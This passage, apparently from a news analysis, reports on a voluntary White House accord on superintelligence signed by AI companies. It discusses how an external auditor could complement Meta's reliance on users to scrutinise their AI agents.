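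The US government has so far left such terms to the companies. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). When Zuckerberg argued for openness in August, he relied on users to scrutinise their own AI agents. By signing, Meta has added outside auditing to that case. An auditor could look for faults that no single user would notice, such as a slight bias spread over thousands of conversations, but only if Meta provides the records and lets the auditor report what they contain.
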